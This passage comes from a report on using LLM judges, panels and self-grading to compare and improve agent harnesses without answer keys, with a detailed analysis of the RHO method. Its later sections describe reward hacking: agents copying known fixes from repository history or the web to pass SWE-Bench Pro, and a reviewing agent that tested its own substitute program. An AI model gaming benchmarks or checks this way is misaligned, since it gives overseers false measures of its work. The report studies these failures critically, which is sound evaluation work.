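A developer may want to know whether to replace the agent's model as well as its harness. If the judge is one of the two models being compared, the $\alpha$ term no longer cancels. In the example above, suppose B still uses the judge's model and solves 64% of tasks, while A now uses another model, solves 66% and writes reports of the same length as B's. B scores 69 and A scores 66, so the authorship bonus puts B ahead even though A solves more tasks.

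The medical rankings show how this can happen. Averaged over all eight judges, Claude Opus 5 came first by a wide margin. The seven other judges gave GPT-5.6 Terra's answers an average place of about 3.7, but Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones, for an average place of about 1.4. Two answers can't share a place, so Claude Opus 5's average with Terra as judge was at least 1.6, and a developer who used Terra as the only judge would have chosen Terra.

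Agents built on different models can score so close together that a judge's preference for its own work could change their ranking. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated customer complaints and had seven models act as the service agent. GPT-5, which was both the main judge and one of the agents, scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro above itself, at about 3.65 against 3.58 out of 5. A judge with a moderately stronger preference for its own work would have reversed the order.

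Judges can also favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that Qwen-based judges favoured a related model in nine of 12 pairings. On the programming problems, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test for the related model GPT-oss-120B as for unrelated models. If a developer is choosing between a large and a small model from one family, some of the bias may therefore cancel out, even when one of the two is the judge. But GPT-5's ratio for its own programs was 20, so the judge could still have a substantial advantage.

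## Choosing the grader: the same model, another model or a panel

A developer who distrusts an agent's grading of its own work can have one or more other models grade that work instead. This still doesn't require an answer key.

| Grader | Cost | Case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | One call per run | Needs no second provider, and favour for its own work partly cancels between two harnesses | Tends to repeat the agent's mistakes |
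| A stronger model | A higher price per call | Notices more errors | May not exist if the agent already uses the best model |
| A model from another family | Access to a second provider | Makes some different mistakes | May make more mistakes |
| A panel of $k$ models | About $k$ calls per run | Members' individual errors partly cancel | Shared errors remain |
| A model that can run code | Many calls per run, plus a copy of the workspace | Can collect facts missing from the trajectory | May test the wrong thing |

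The price of grading varies widely between models. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as patch reviewers, each able to run code in a copy of the project. A review cost an average of 8.6 cents with Opus 5.5, 3.2 cents with Sonnet 5.5 and half a cent with Haiku 5.5. At those prices, grading 400 runs (four harnesses on a hundred tasks) would cost about $35, $13 or $2. A panel of nine reviewers at the Opus price would cost about $310 for the same runs.

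### When the grader shares the agent's mistakes

A grader is mainly useful for catching errors that the agent's own checks miss, but one with the same blind spots as the agent will miss them too.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work this out for two models that judge the same claims. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

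$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose the agent accepts 30 of 100 false claims as true, and the grader accepts 30 of the same 100. If their errors are independent, the grader accepts about 9 of the agent's 30 errors and catches the other 21. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it catches only 10 or 11, and if the correlation is 1, it catches none. The grader's accuracy on the 100 claims is 70% in all three cases.

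Shared mistakes can also make a better harness look worse. Suppose harness B solves five tasks that harness A gets wrong, but fails two that A solves. B solves three more tasks than A overall. If the grader makes the same mistakes as A on the five tasks, it passes A's wrong answers and rejects B's correct ones. If it also grades the other two tasks correctly, it scores B seven tasks lower than A.

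Some shared mistakes are detectable without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite in separate calls, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

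### A different model or a better one

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a grader helps by comparing the accuracy of the answers the grader accepts with the accuracy of all the answers. Across nine sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, the gain was smallest when models graded their own answers, larger when the grader was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a different family. Graders also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were grading.

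The stronger models gained almost nothing from grading their own answers. One likely reason is that they had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered single questions, so the study doesn't show how large the gains would be for agents.

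Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit from using models from different families. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

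The formula shows that a small loss of accuracy can cancel nearly all the benefit of a less correlated grader. If the agent and the grader each accept 25% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 13.0% to 11.1%. If the new grader accepts 30% of false claims, shared errors fall only to 12.7%. The two studies' results may also differ because Lu and colleagues' graders read another model's reasoning, which could persuade a model that reasons the same way. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that neither model had written.

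A test of code review also suggests that a grader's strength can matter more than its family. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a reviewer could revise the first model's program. GPT-5.5's success rate rose by 12.9 percentage points when it reviewed its own programs and by 18.1 when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Claude, the stronger programmer, gained nothing from reviewing its own programs, because it repaired three and broke three others. Its success rate fell significantly when GPT-5.5 reviewed them.

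*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges of phone-operating agents ranged from 76% to 91% in accuracy, and that the choice of judge changed an agent's ranking by up to 13 places. Among the competitive methods, a stronger judge model improved accuracy more than an elaborate grading prompt did.

An outside grader can still be more lenient towards some agents than others. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which used real web-browsing runs, one judge based on GPT-4o accepted 4.7% to 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. Judges showed almost no special leniency towards GPT-4o's own runs, but they accepted more failures from the more capable agents, whose mistakes were apparently more convincing.

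### Better models make more similar mistakes

The strongest alternative grader may also share more of a strong agent's errors than a weaker one would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

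When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overrated less accurate ones, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. The same error would penalise harness B in the example above.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved.

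Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same tempting wrong option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, where models from different providers made the same confident errors more often than chance would predict.

Models can become more similar as they improve and still leave fewer errors undetected, because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent and its grader each accept 30% of false claims with a correlation of 0.3, and their successors each accept 10% with a correlation of 0.6. The share of false claims that both accept falls from 15.3% to 6.4%. But the share of the agent's errors that the grader catches also falls, from 49% to 36%, so the grader becomes less useful for finding the mistakes that remain.

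### Nine judges, about two votes

Panels should help if their members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on natural language inference, in which a model reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item, and counted the most common label as correct. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

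Averaging votes reduces random error less when the voters' errors are correlated. If $k$ judges have errors of similar size with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that would reduce it equally is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation in the panel was 0.391, which gives

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}\approx2.18.$$

Five such judges would already provide about 1.95 effective votes, and no number of them could provide more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

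The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation of nine independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. All nine panel judges were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label, so there was no disagreement to signal a mistake. Choosing models from different families helped little, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families.

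The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel was still better than a judge picked at random.

These results may not carry over directly to agent trajectories. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. That task is closer to comparing two agent runs, but the responses are much shorter than most trajectories.

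Kohli notes that correlations may differ for open-ended work and code review. Judges might miss different errors in a long trajectory because it gives them more places to find one, but a convincing final message could mislead them all. Measuring effective votes for a particular agent requires labelled runs, because the formula uses correlations between errors rather than between verdicts. Kohli's estimate stabilized at about 200 items.

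Other panels have had mixed results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 judge set-ups provided about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right, but models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

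Enlarging a panel by calling the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries of one, three and five copies of a small Qwen model scored 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%.

Average correlation can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all the models would fail on only about 2.3% of problems. No method that selects one of the models' answers can be right on those 17 problems.

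### Evidence from outside the model

Every member of a panel reads the same trajectory, so adding graders doesn't add evidence. Opening an output file, running the program or looking up a source can provide new evidence, and the result doesn't depend on what the models learned in training.

*AJ-Bench* measured the benefit of tools by giving the same judge models the same trajectories with and without them. The 516 trajectories came from web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so the judge could inspect the final state. They scored judges by F1, which is high only when a judge accepts most of the successful runs and few of the failed ones.

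With tools that gave them access to evidence, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. This put DeepSeek ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, which scored 75.1. The gains were large for presentations (31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek) but small for one type of database task (2 and 6 points).

Tools don't help every judge. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of recorded long computer tasks, either reading the whole recording in one prompt or searching it with tools. On the harder tasks, tools raised GPT-5.5's accuracy, averaged over successful and failed runs, from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. Judges can also confirm the requested result but miss harmful side effects. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run that updated a project as requested but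 also posted to a channel for all staff.

A judge that runs code may not run the code it is supposed to grade. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own version and tested only that version. A developer can prevent this by using a script to run the submitted program and giving the output to the grader.

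Even real tests can miss wrong patches. Shen and colleagues took 90 Django patches that had passed a benchmark's official tests, and counted 55 as wrong after stronger tests and a manual review of the labels. The Claude models reviewing the patches could write and run their own tests, but each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort setting. Opus did better with more effort, accepting 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because the bug reports for 32 of the 55 patches may not have required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked.

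Reliable outside evidence helps. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, giving a failure message after each failed request raised the share of 20-request chains ending in working code from 51% to 59%. But the messages relied on hidden tests, which a developer without an answer key doesn't have.

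## One full round of label-free improvement, with its results

*Retrospective Harness Optimization* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines self-validation, self-consistency and pairwise self-preference into one round of harness improvement without an answer key. Its method, RHO, starts from tasks the agent has already attempted and ends with either an edited harness or the original. The same model, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, attempts the tasks, diagnoses the runs, edits the harness and chooses among the edits. The researchers used ground truth only afterwards, to measure the result on held-out tasks.

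### How the round works

Rerunning every past task would cost too much, so RHO picks ten from a pool. The pool held 100 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. The ten should be hard, because easy tasks expose few faults in the harness. They should also be varied, so that the edits don't all address one kind of failure. GPT-5.5 reads each task with a shortened record of one earlier attempt and rates its difficulty from 0 to 10. It also describes the problem in a few abstract sentences, without project names or file paths. For example, it might say that the task requires changes in several modules and that one is usually missed. An embedding model then turns each description into a vector, so that similar problems get similar vectors.

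To balance the two aims, RHO uses a determinantal point process, a standard tool for choosing varied sets. Up to constants, it looks for the set $Y$ of ten tasks that maximises

$$\theta\sum_{i\in Y}\log \rho_i+(1-\theta)\log\det S_Y.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is a task's difficulty rating divided by the highest rating in the pool, and $S_Y$ is the matrix of cosine similarities between the chosen tasks' descriptions. The determinant is 1 when the descriptions have nothing in common and 0 when two are identical. Pan and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.7. At that setting, adding a second task half as hard as the first lowers the score about as much as adding one that is equally hard but has a similarity of 0.9 to the first. Checking every possible set of ten would take too long, so a program adds one task at a time.

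The agent then attempts each of the ten tasks three times with the current harness, which was empty at the start of these experiments. The tasks must allow a clean restart, which rules out work such as sending a real payment. For each task, the model reads all three runs in a new call. In the self-validation step, it marks each run as successful or not and explains any failures. To check self-consistency, it looks for where the runs diverged and why. It also suggests one general improvement and gives the task a severity from 0 to 1, with 0.4 to 0.7 for disagreement or mixed success and 0.8 or more for a clear failure.

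Three more calls each receive a copy of the harness and the ten diagnoses, sorted by severity. Each call edits its copy independently and can add instructions, skills or programs. The agent attempts the ten tasks once with each of the three candidate harnesses, and GPT-5.5 compares every new run with a baseline run, one of the three original attempts at the same task. All three candidates face the same baseline run. The model gives a score $r$ from −10, if the candidate's run is much worse, to +10, if it is much better. Candidate $j$ gets the average

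$$S_j=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t\in Y} r(t,\tau_{t,0},\tau_{t,j}),$$

where $\tau_{t,0}$ is the baseline run on task $t$ and $\tau_{t,j}$ is the candidate's run. RHO adopts the candidate with the highest average if that average is above zero, and otherwise keeps the original harness.

| Step | Agent calls |
|---|---|
| Three runs of each task with the original harness | 30 |
| One diagnosis per task | 10 |
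| Three candidate harnesses | 3 |
| One run of each task with each candidate | 30 |
| One comparison per task and candidate | 30 |
| **Total** | **103** |

The total excludes the 100 short calls that rate task difficulty. On SWE-Bench Pro, the round and the held-out test together took 23 hours of agent time, compared with about 9 hours to test the original harness alone.

An average above zero can easily arise by chance. If none of the three edits had any effect, the baseline and the three candidates would be equally likely to look best, so at least one candidate would beat the baseline about three times in four, ignoring ties and position bias. The edits were also meant to fix these same ten tasks, so a good score on them is weak evidence about new tasks.

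The comparison has biases in both directions. In early trials, GPT-5.5 tended to favour the run it saw second, so Pan and colleagues always put the candidate first. That order makes candidates harder to accept but doesn't remove the bias. The model also sees both harnesses, one empty and the other containing its own edits, so its preference for its own work may still favour the candidate, even though it produced both runs.

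### The held-out results

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, a patch must pass the project's own tests. Terminal-Bench 2 consists of command-line tasks. GAIA-2 simulates apps such as email and calendars, where new events arrive while the agent works. With $n$ held-out tasks and pass rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ before and after, the gain has a standard error of roughly

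$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}},$$

if the two sets of results are independent samples. The last column uses this formula.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Original harness | RHO | Gain in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 59% | 78% | +19 | +6 to +32 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 59 | 71% | 76% | +5 | −11 to +21 |
| GAIA-2 | 100 | 29% | 37% | +8 | −5 to +21 |

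Only the gain on SWE-Bench Pro clearly exceeds sampling error. But both harnesses attempted the same tasks, so counting how many changed from fail to pass and how many from pass to fail would give a more sensitive test. The paper reports only totals, but the totals limit what those counts could be.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the new harness solved three more tasks than the old one. Even if it gained three tasks and lost none, chance would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time. On GAIA-2, the net gain of eight tasks would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the new harness lost no more than two tasks that the old one had solved. So few losses seem unlikely, because repeated runs of one agent often differ. On SWE-Bench Pro, the net gain of 19 tasks passes the threshold in every case. Even with the least favourable split, 41 tasks gained and 22 lost, chance would produce one that uneven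 only about 2% of the time.

These calculations account for chance in the choice of tasks and in single runs, but not in the optimisation itself, because Pan and colleagues report only one set of three candidates for each benchmark. Another round on the same past tasks could produce better or worse edits.

The GAIA-2 grades also depend partly on a language model, which the official checker uses as a judge. The researchers used GPT-5.5 for this too. They also let the agent send the user four messages per turn instead of one. Both harnesses had the same judge and message limit, so neither choice necessarily favoured RHO, but the result is less independent than a score from a fixed test suite.

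With the edited harness, the agent took 61% more actions to verify its work on SWE-Bench Pro, and most of the additional successes came on tasks that needed many steps. One tool that RHO added finds the Go programming tools, which the test machines kept in an unusual place. Finding them could easily turn a failed attempt into a success. The same tool warns about temporary Python files that don't belong in a patch, but this probably mattered less for the measured gain because the researchers' grading script already removed cache files.

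### How much the choice among candidates added

Pan and colleagues ran all three candidates on the held-out tasks. The pass rates show how much of the gain came from writing the edits and how much from choosing among them.

| Benchmark | Original harness | Lowest candidate | Average candidate | Chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 59% | 73% | 79% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 71% | 71% | 74% | 76% |
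| GAIA-2 | 29% | 32% | 34% | 37% |

The average candidate improved on the original harness by 20, 3 and 5 points. Choosing a candidate by self-preference instead of at random changed the result by −1, +2 and +3 points. Nearly all of the measured gain on SWE-Bench Pro therefore came from the edits.

The averages also imply the scores of the remaining candidates. On SWE-Bench Pro, the third candidate must have scored about 86%, roughly 8 points higher than the harness self-preference selected. On the other two benchmarks, self-preference apparently selected the best of the three, or one tied for best.

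Pan and colleagues point out that the method never chose the lowest-scoring candidate. Random choice would also avoid it on all three benchmarks with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. About 15% of the time, random choice would match the method's full record by picking the best candidate on at least two benchmarks and no worse than the middle one on the third. The candidates' scores are also uncertain by several points, so their order may be wrong. Three choices between candidates with such similar scores barely test whether self-preference can select a harness.

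These results test the acceptance rule even less, because no candidate scored below the original harness on the held-out tasks, so there was no clearly harmful edit to reject. The lowest candidate on Terminal-Bench 2 only matched the original, although the paper describes even the lowest candidates as meaningful improvements.

The paper's other label-free methods provide more evidence that the edits mattered most. ReasoningBank extracts lessons from past runs and retrieves the most relevant one for each new task. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a list of useful facts and procedures. Sleep-time Compute writes notes in advance for the agent to read. All three used the same ten tasks as RHO.

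| Method | Agent calls before testing | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2 | GAIA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 0 | 59% | 71% | 29% |
| ReasoningBank | 10 | 61% | 73% | 28% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 60 | 62% | 73% | 30% |
| Sleep-time Compute | 120 | 64% | 73% | 32% |
| RHO | 103 | 78% | 76% | 37% |

Sleep-time Compute used more agent calls than RHO, and its candidates went through the same kind of pairwise comparison in this experiment, so neither extra computing nor the selection step easily explains RHO's 14-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro. The diagnoses or RHO's freedom to write programs as well as notes may explain it. On the other two benchmarks, the leads of 3 and 5 points are within sampling error. The researchers also adapted some of these methods. For example, the original Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its list after every task, but their version updates it after all the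 attempts, so these results may not reflect the original's performance.

### What the diagnoses contributed

To test the diagnoses, Pan and colleagues removed parts of them before the model wrote its edits. In one version, the model received the raw runs with no diagnosis.

| Information given to the editing model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2 | GAIA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full diagnosis | 78% | 76% | 37% |
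| Without self-validation | 70% | 73% | 30% |
| Without self-consistency | 56% | 75% | 27% |
| Raw runs only | 60% | 75% | 29% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, removing self-consistency erased the gain, while removing self-validation lowered the score by 8 points, a drop that could be due to chance. This makes sense if the agent had already fixed most of the errors that its own checks could find. Comparing a run with a more successful one can reveal things that rechecking a single run would miss, such as where a tool is located.

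On Terminal-Bench 2, the rows differ by no more than two tasks, so they give almost no evidence about which part matters. The GAIA-2 differences are larger but still within sampling error. On SWE-Bench Pro, two candidates written from the same full diagnoses differed by about 13 points, so some of the drop without self-consistency may come from an unlucky set of edits.

The choice of tasks seemed to matter just as much. On SWE-Bench Pro, the final harness scored 64% when the researchers chose the ten past tasks at random, 62% when they chose only for difficulty and 58% when they chose only for variety. Pan and colleagues explain that choosing by difficulty alone gave them a cluster of similar tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why random tasks, which should be fairly varied, also did poorly. They report only one result for each way of choosing, so the ten tasks that RHO picked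 may have included, by chance, a run that led to one very valuable edit.

### Comparison with an optimiser that uses labels

Meta-Harness follows a similar cycle but grades each candidate with ground truth. A coding agent reads the earlier harnesses, their scores and their runs, then proposes new versions. After one round with three candidates, the selected harness scored 62% on the held-out SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 78% for RHO. After ten rounds, Meta-Harness reached 80%.

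Pan and colleagues describe the one-round comparison on the project's website as having a matched budget. The two methods produced the same number of candidates, but Meta-Harness made 41 agent calls and RHO made 103. Meta-Harness needs 10 calls to run the original harness and 31 for each round, so three rounds would have taken 103 calls, the same number as RHO. The paper gives results only for one round and for ten, which took 320 calls.

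The comparison is also weak evidence about the value of labels, because Meta-Harness had so few. It graded each candidate on the same ten tasks that RHO used, with one attempt per task. A pass rate measured this way has a standard error of about 15 points, so Meta-Harness could easily pick the wrong candidate even though each grade was correct.

RHO's candidates scored 79% on average, so RHO would probably have beaten one-round Meta-Harness even if it had picked a candidate at random. The difference between the two methods must therefore come mostly from the edits they proposed. Ten-round Meta-Harness scored 80% against RHO's 78%, a difference of two tasks that could be due to chance. Comparing the two selection signals would require applying both to the same candidates.

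Newer optimisers still rely on labels to choose the final harness. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), for example, changes which tasks guide the edits as the harness improves, but makes the final choice by score on a separate development set.

### Could the agent have looked up the answers?

The paper prints one of the SWE-Bench Pro harnesses in full, and part of the harness's advice raises doubts about the main result. The second of its six steps is to look for "an existing reference when the task sounds like a known fix", including in the project's local history and public repository. A checklist in the same harness gives similar advice for tasks that involve a missing file.

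SWE-Bench Pro builds its tasks from changes that developers have already made to real projects, so a project's complete history contains the answer even if the agent's working files come from an earlier date. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains that the benchmark's original setup reset the files but left the later history in place. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which introduces a cleaned-up successor, cites a 2025 report of this leak, so the problem was public before RHO appeared.

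Telling a model to search the history can raise its score by about as much as RHO did. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), two Qwen models scored 17 and 21 points higher when told to inspect the history than in runs where the later history was missing. Without such an instruction, GPT-5.4 gained only 3.3 points from access to the later history. If GPT-5.5 behaved similarly, it would have used the leak only occasionally with its original harness, and the new advice could have made it use it much more often.

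The public web can leak answers too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. Claude Opus 4.8 found the fix online in 57% of its runs and in the project's history in 9%. After Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Scores generally fell less for GPT models.

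Several facts weaken the case against RHO. Its advice is conditional and only one step of six, whereas the experiment with the Qwen models gave a direct instruction. The large increase in verification suggests that the harness also improved the agent's work in other ways. The printed harness may also not be the one that scored 78%. The paper says it prints the highest-scoring harness for each benchmark, which on SWE-Bench Pro would be the candidate with about 86%, and its main text describes a tool with a different name from the one in the printed files. All three candidates came from the same diagnoses, but that doesn't show whether they all included the advice.

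The description of the setup doesn't settle whether the agents could have copied existing fixes. Each agent received "a fresh clone of the upstream repository at its base commit". A clone includes later changes unless its history stops at the base commit. Pan and colleagues don't say whether it did, whether the agent could reach the internet, or whether they checked the successful runs for copied fixes. They do discuss a comparable risk on Terminal-Bench 2, where only the instructions stopped the agent from reading the tests.

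If one of three runs had found a fix in the history, RHO could have inadvertently turned this into general advice to search the history. Comparing the runs would have identified the search as the reason for the success, and the judge would have preferred new runs that copied the developers' solution. Those copies would also have passed the held-out tests. This would fit the large drop without self-consistency, but so would a legitimate lesson about where to find a tool.

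OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks have serious faults, such as tests that require details missing from the task description. A correct solution can fail such tests, but a copy of the developers' own change would normally pass.

It is sensible for a company's own agent to look through past fixes, but the history can't contain a fix for a bug that nobody has solved. Any part of the 19-point gain that came from seeing later changes in the history would therefore disappear in ordinary use. Rerunning the original and edited harnesses with the later history removed and internet access blocked would show how large that part is.

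No independent group seems to have published such a test or any other replication of RHO. The project's website repeats the June results under the title *Evolving Agents in the Dark* and offers versions of the method for Claude Code and Codex, so other teams can try it.

### Other studies of harness gains

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a related method that writes a separate harness for each task. The harness specifies a team of agents, including their roles, instructions, what they tell one another and the order in which they work. After each attempt, an LLM judge compares the output with the previous harness's output, and the model uses the history of these verdicts to write the next version. Each update needs only one run and one comparison, but the method depends on several updates in a row.

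Lee and colleagues tested the method on 30 invented machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. With the improved harnesses, three Claude models won more comparisons than the same models did at higher effort settings. Opus 4.8 with an improved harness cost up to 60% less than at the highest effort setting. The number of tokens the agents wrote stayed almost constant, so longer output probably doesn't explain the result.

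LLM judges provided both the feedback and the final scores, so this experiment gives only limited support to RHO. It shows that repeated feedback from a judge can produce work that judges prefer, but not whether more of the work was correct. RHO's held-out tests at least measure something other than preference.

Two studies from autumn 2026 used ground truth to find out which changes to a harness help. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into four parts: the agent's role, strategy, format rules and rules for controlling its own behaviour. They tested a small model on 134 text-based household tasks. Optimising only the control rules raised success from 64.2% to 76.1%, while optimising any other part alone made no clear difference. The useful rules were simple, such as not repeating an action that had no effect and stopping once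 the goal was met.

Optimising only the control rules with 32 trial runs gave a success rate of 76.1%. Nguyen and colleagues also tried dividing 64 runs equally among all four parts, but this gave only 65.7%, because 16 runs per part were too few for the optimiser to accept any edit. Using all 64 on the control rules gave 72.4%, a gain over the original harness that was not quite statistically significant. On a shopping benchmark, even a full budget for the control rules produced no improvement, apparently because the agent had no recurring fault that a general rule could fix. RHO may also depend on such faults, since its clearest gain came on the benchmark where the agent could learn a specific fact about its tools or, possibly, a way to find the answers.

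In the other study, Kim and colleagues asked whether a better harness lets an agent solve new tasks or only makes it more reliable on tasks it could already solve. On a legal classification benchmark, optimising the harness raised single-attempt accuracy by 25 points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the original harness had solved at least once in 64 attempts. When each harness had 64 attempts per task, the new one solved only 3% more of them.

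RHO's results come from single attempts, so they can't separate these two kinds of improvement. Its diagnosis step seems better suited to improving reliability, because the model can use one successful run out of three to identify what the other two should have done, but has no successful example to use if all three fail in the same way.

Kim and colleagues also found that gains can disappear on new kinds of tasks. They tested an optimised harness on three other classification benchmarks, and on each it solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts than the original harness, by 6 to 11 points. In one case, optimisation had made the harness allow several labels in an answer, which suited legal cases with several charges but not banking requests that needed exactly one. RHO's past and held-out tasks always came from the same benchmark, so its results don't show whether the edits would help on other kinds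 of tasks.

A developer could also spend the extra computing on simpler methods, such as making several independent attempts or revising one attempt repeatedly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared these methods with harness evolution on the same budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, evolving a shared harness did not consistently beat them, and it brought only marginal gains on held-out tasks.

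Pan and colleagues didn't compare RHO with using the same number of calls for extra attempts at future tasks. RHO's 103 calls would be enough for about one extra attempt at each of 100 future tasks. That would help only if the agent could recognise the better result, which it often can't. With 1,000 future tasks, the calls would cover an extra attempt at only one in ten, so editing the harness becomes the better use of them if the improvement lasts.

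## What happens when the loop is repeated

RHO's held-out results come from one round. A developer could run more rounds, each starting from the last edited harness and using the same model as the grader. But every round keeps the edits that the grader rates highly, including the ones it overrates, so a grader that is good enough for one round may not be good enough for many rounds.

### Why repetition magnifies a grader's errors

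Suppose an edit truly changes the pass rate by $u$ points, and the grader misjudges the change by $e$ points, so the developer sees $s=u+e$. If both vary normally and independently, with an average true effect of $\mu$ and an average error of zero, the expected true effect of an edit with measured gain $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid s]=\mu+r(s-\mu),\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

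where $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $u$ and $e$. In the first round, edits might help as often as they harm ($\mu=0$), and their effects might vary as much as the errors do ($r=0.5$). An edit that seems to gain 6 points then really gains 3 on average. After several rounds, the easy improvements are gone. If a typical edit now costs a point and true effects vary only a third as much as the errors, $r$ is 0.1, and an edit that seems to gain 6 points loses 0.3 on average.

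Errors due to chance don't carry over, because the next round uses new rollouts. But if the grader overrates part of the edit itself, such as a rule that makes reports sound thorough, that part stays in the harness and later rounds build on it.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to work out exactly. A model can produce five outputs:

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Grader's score |
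|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
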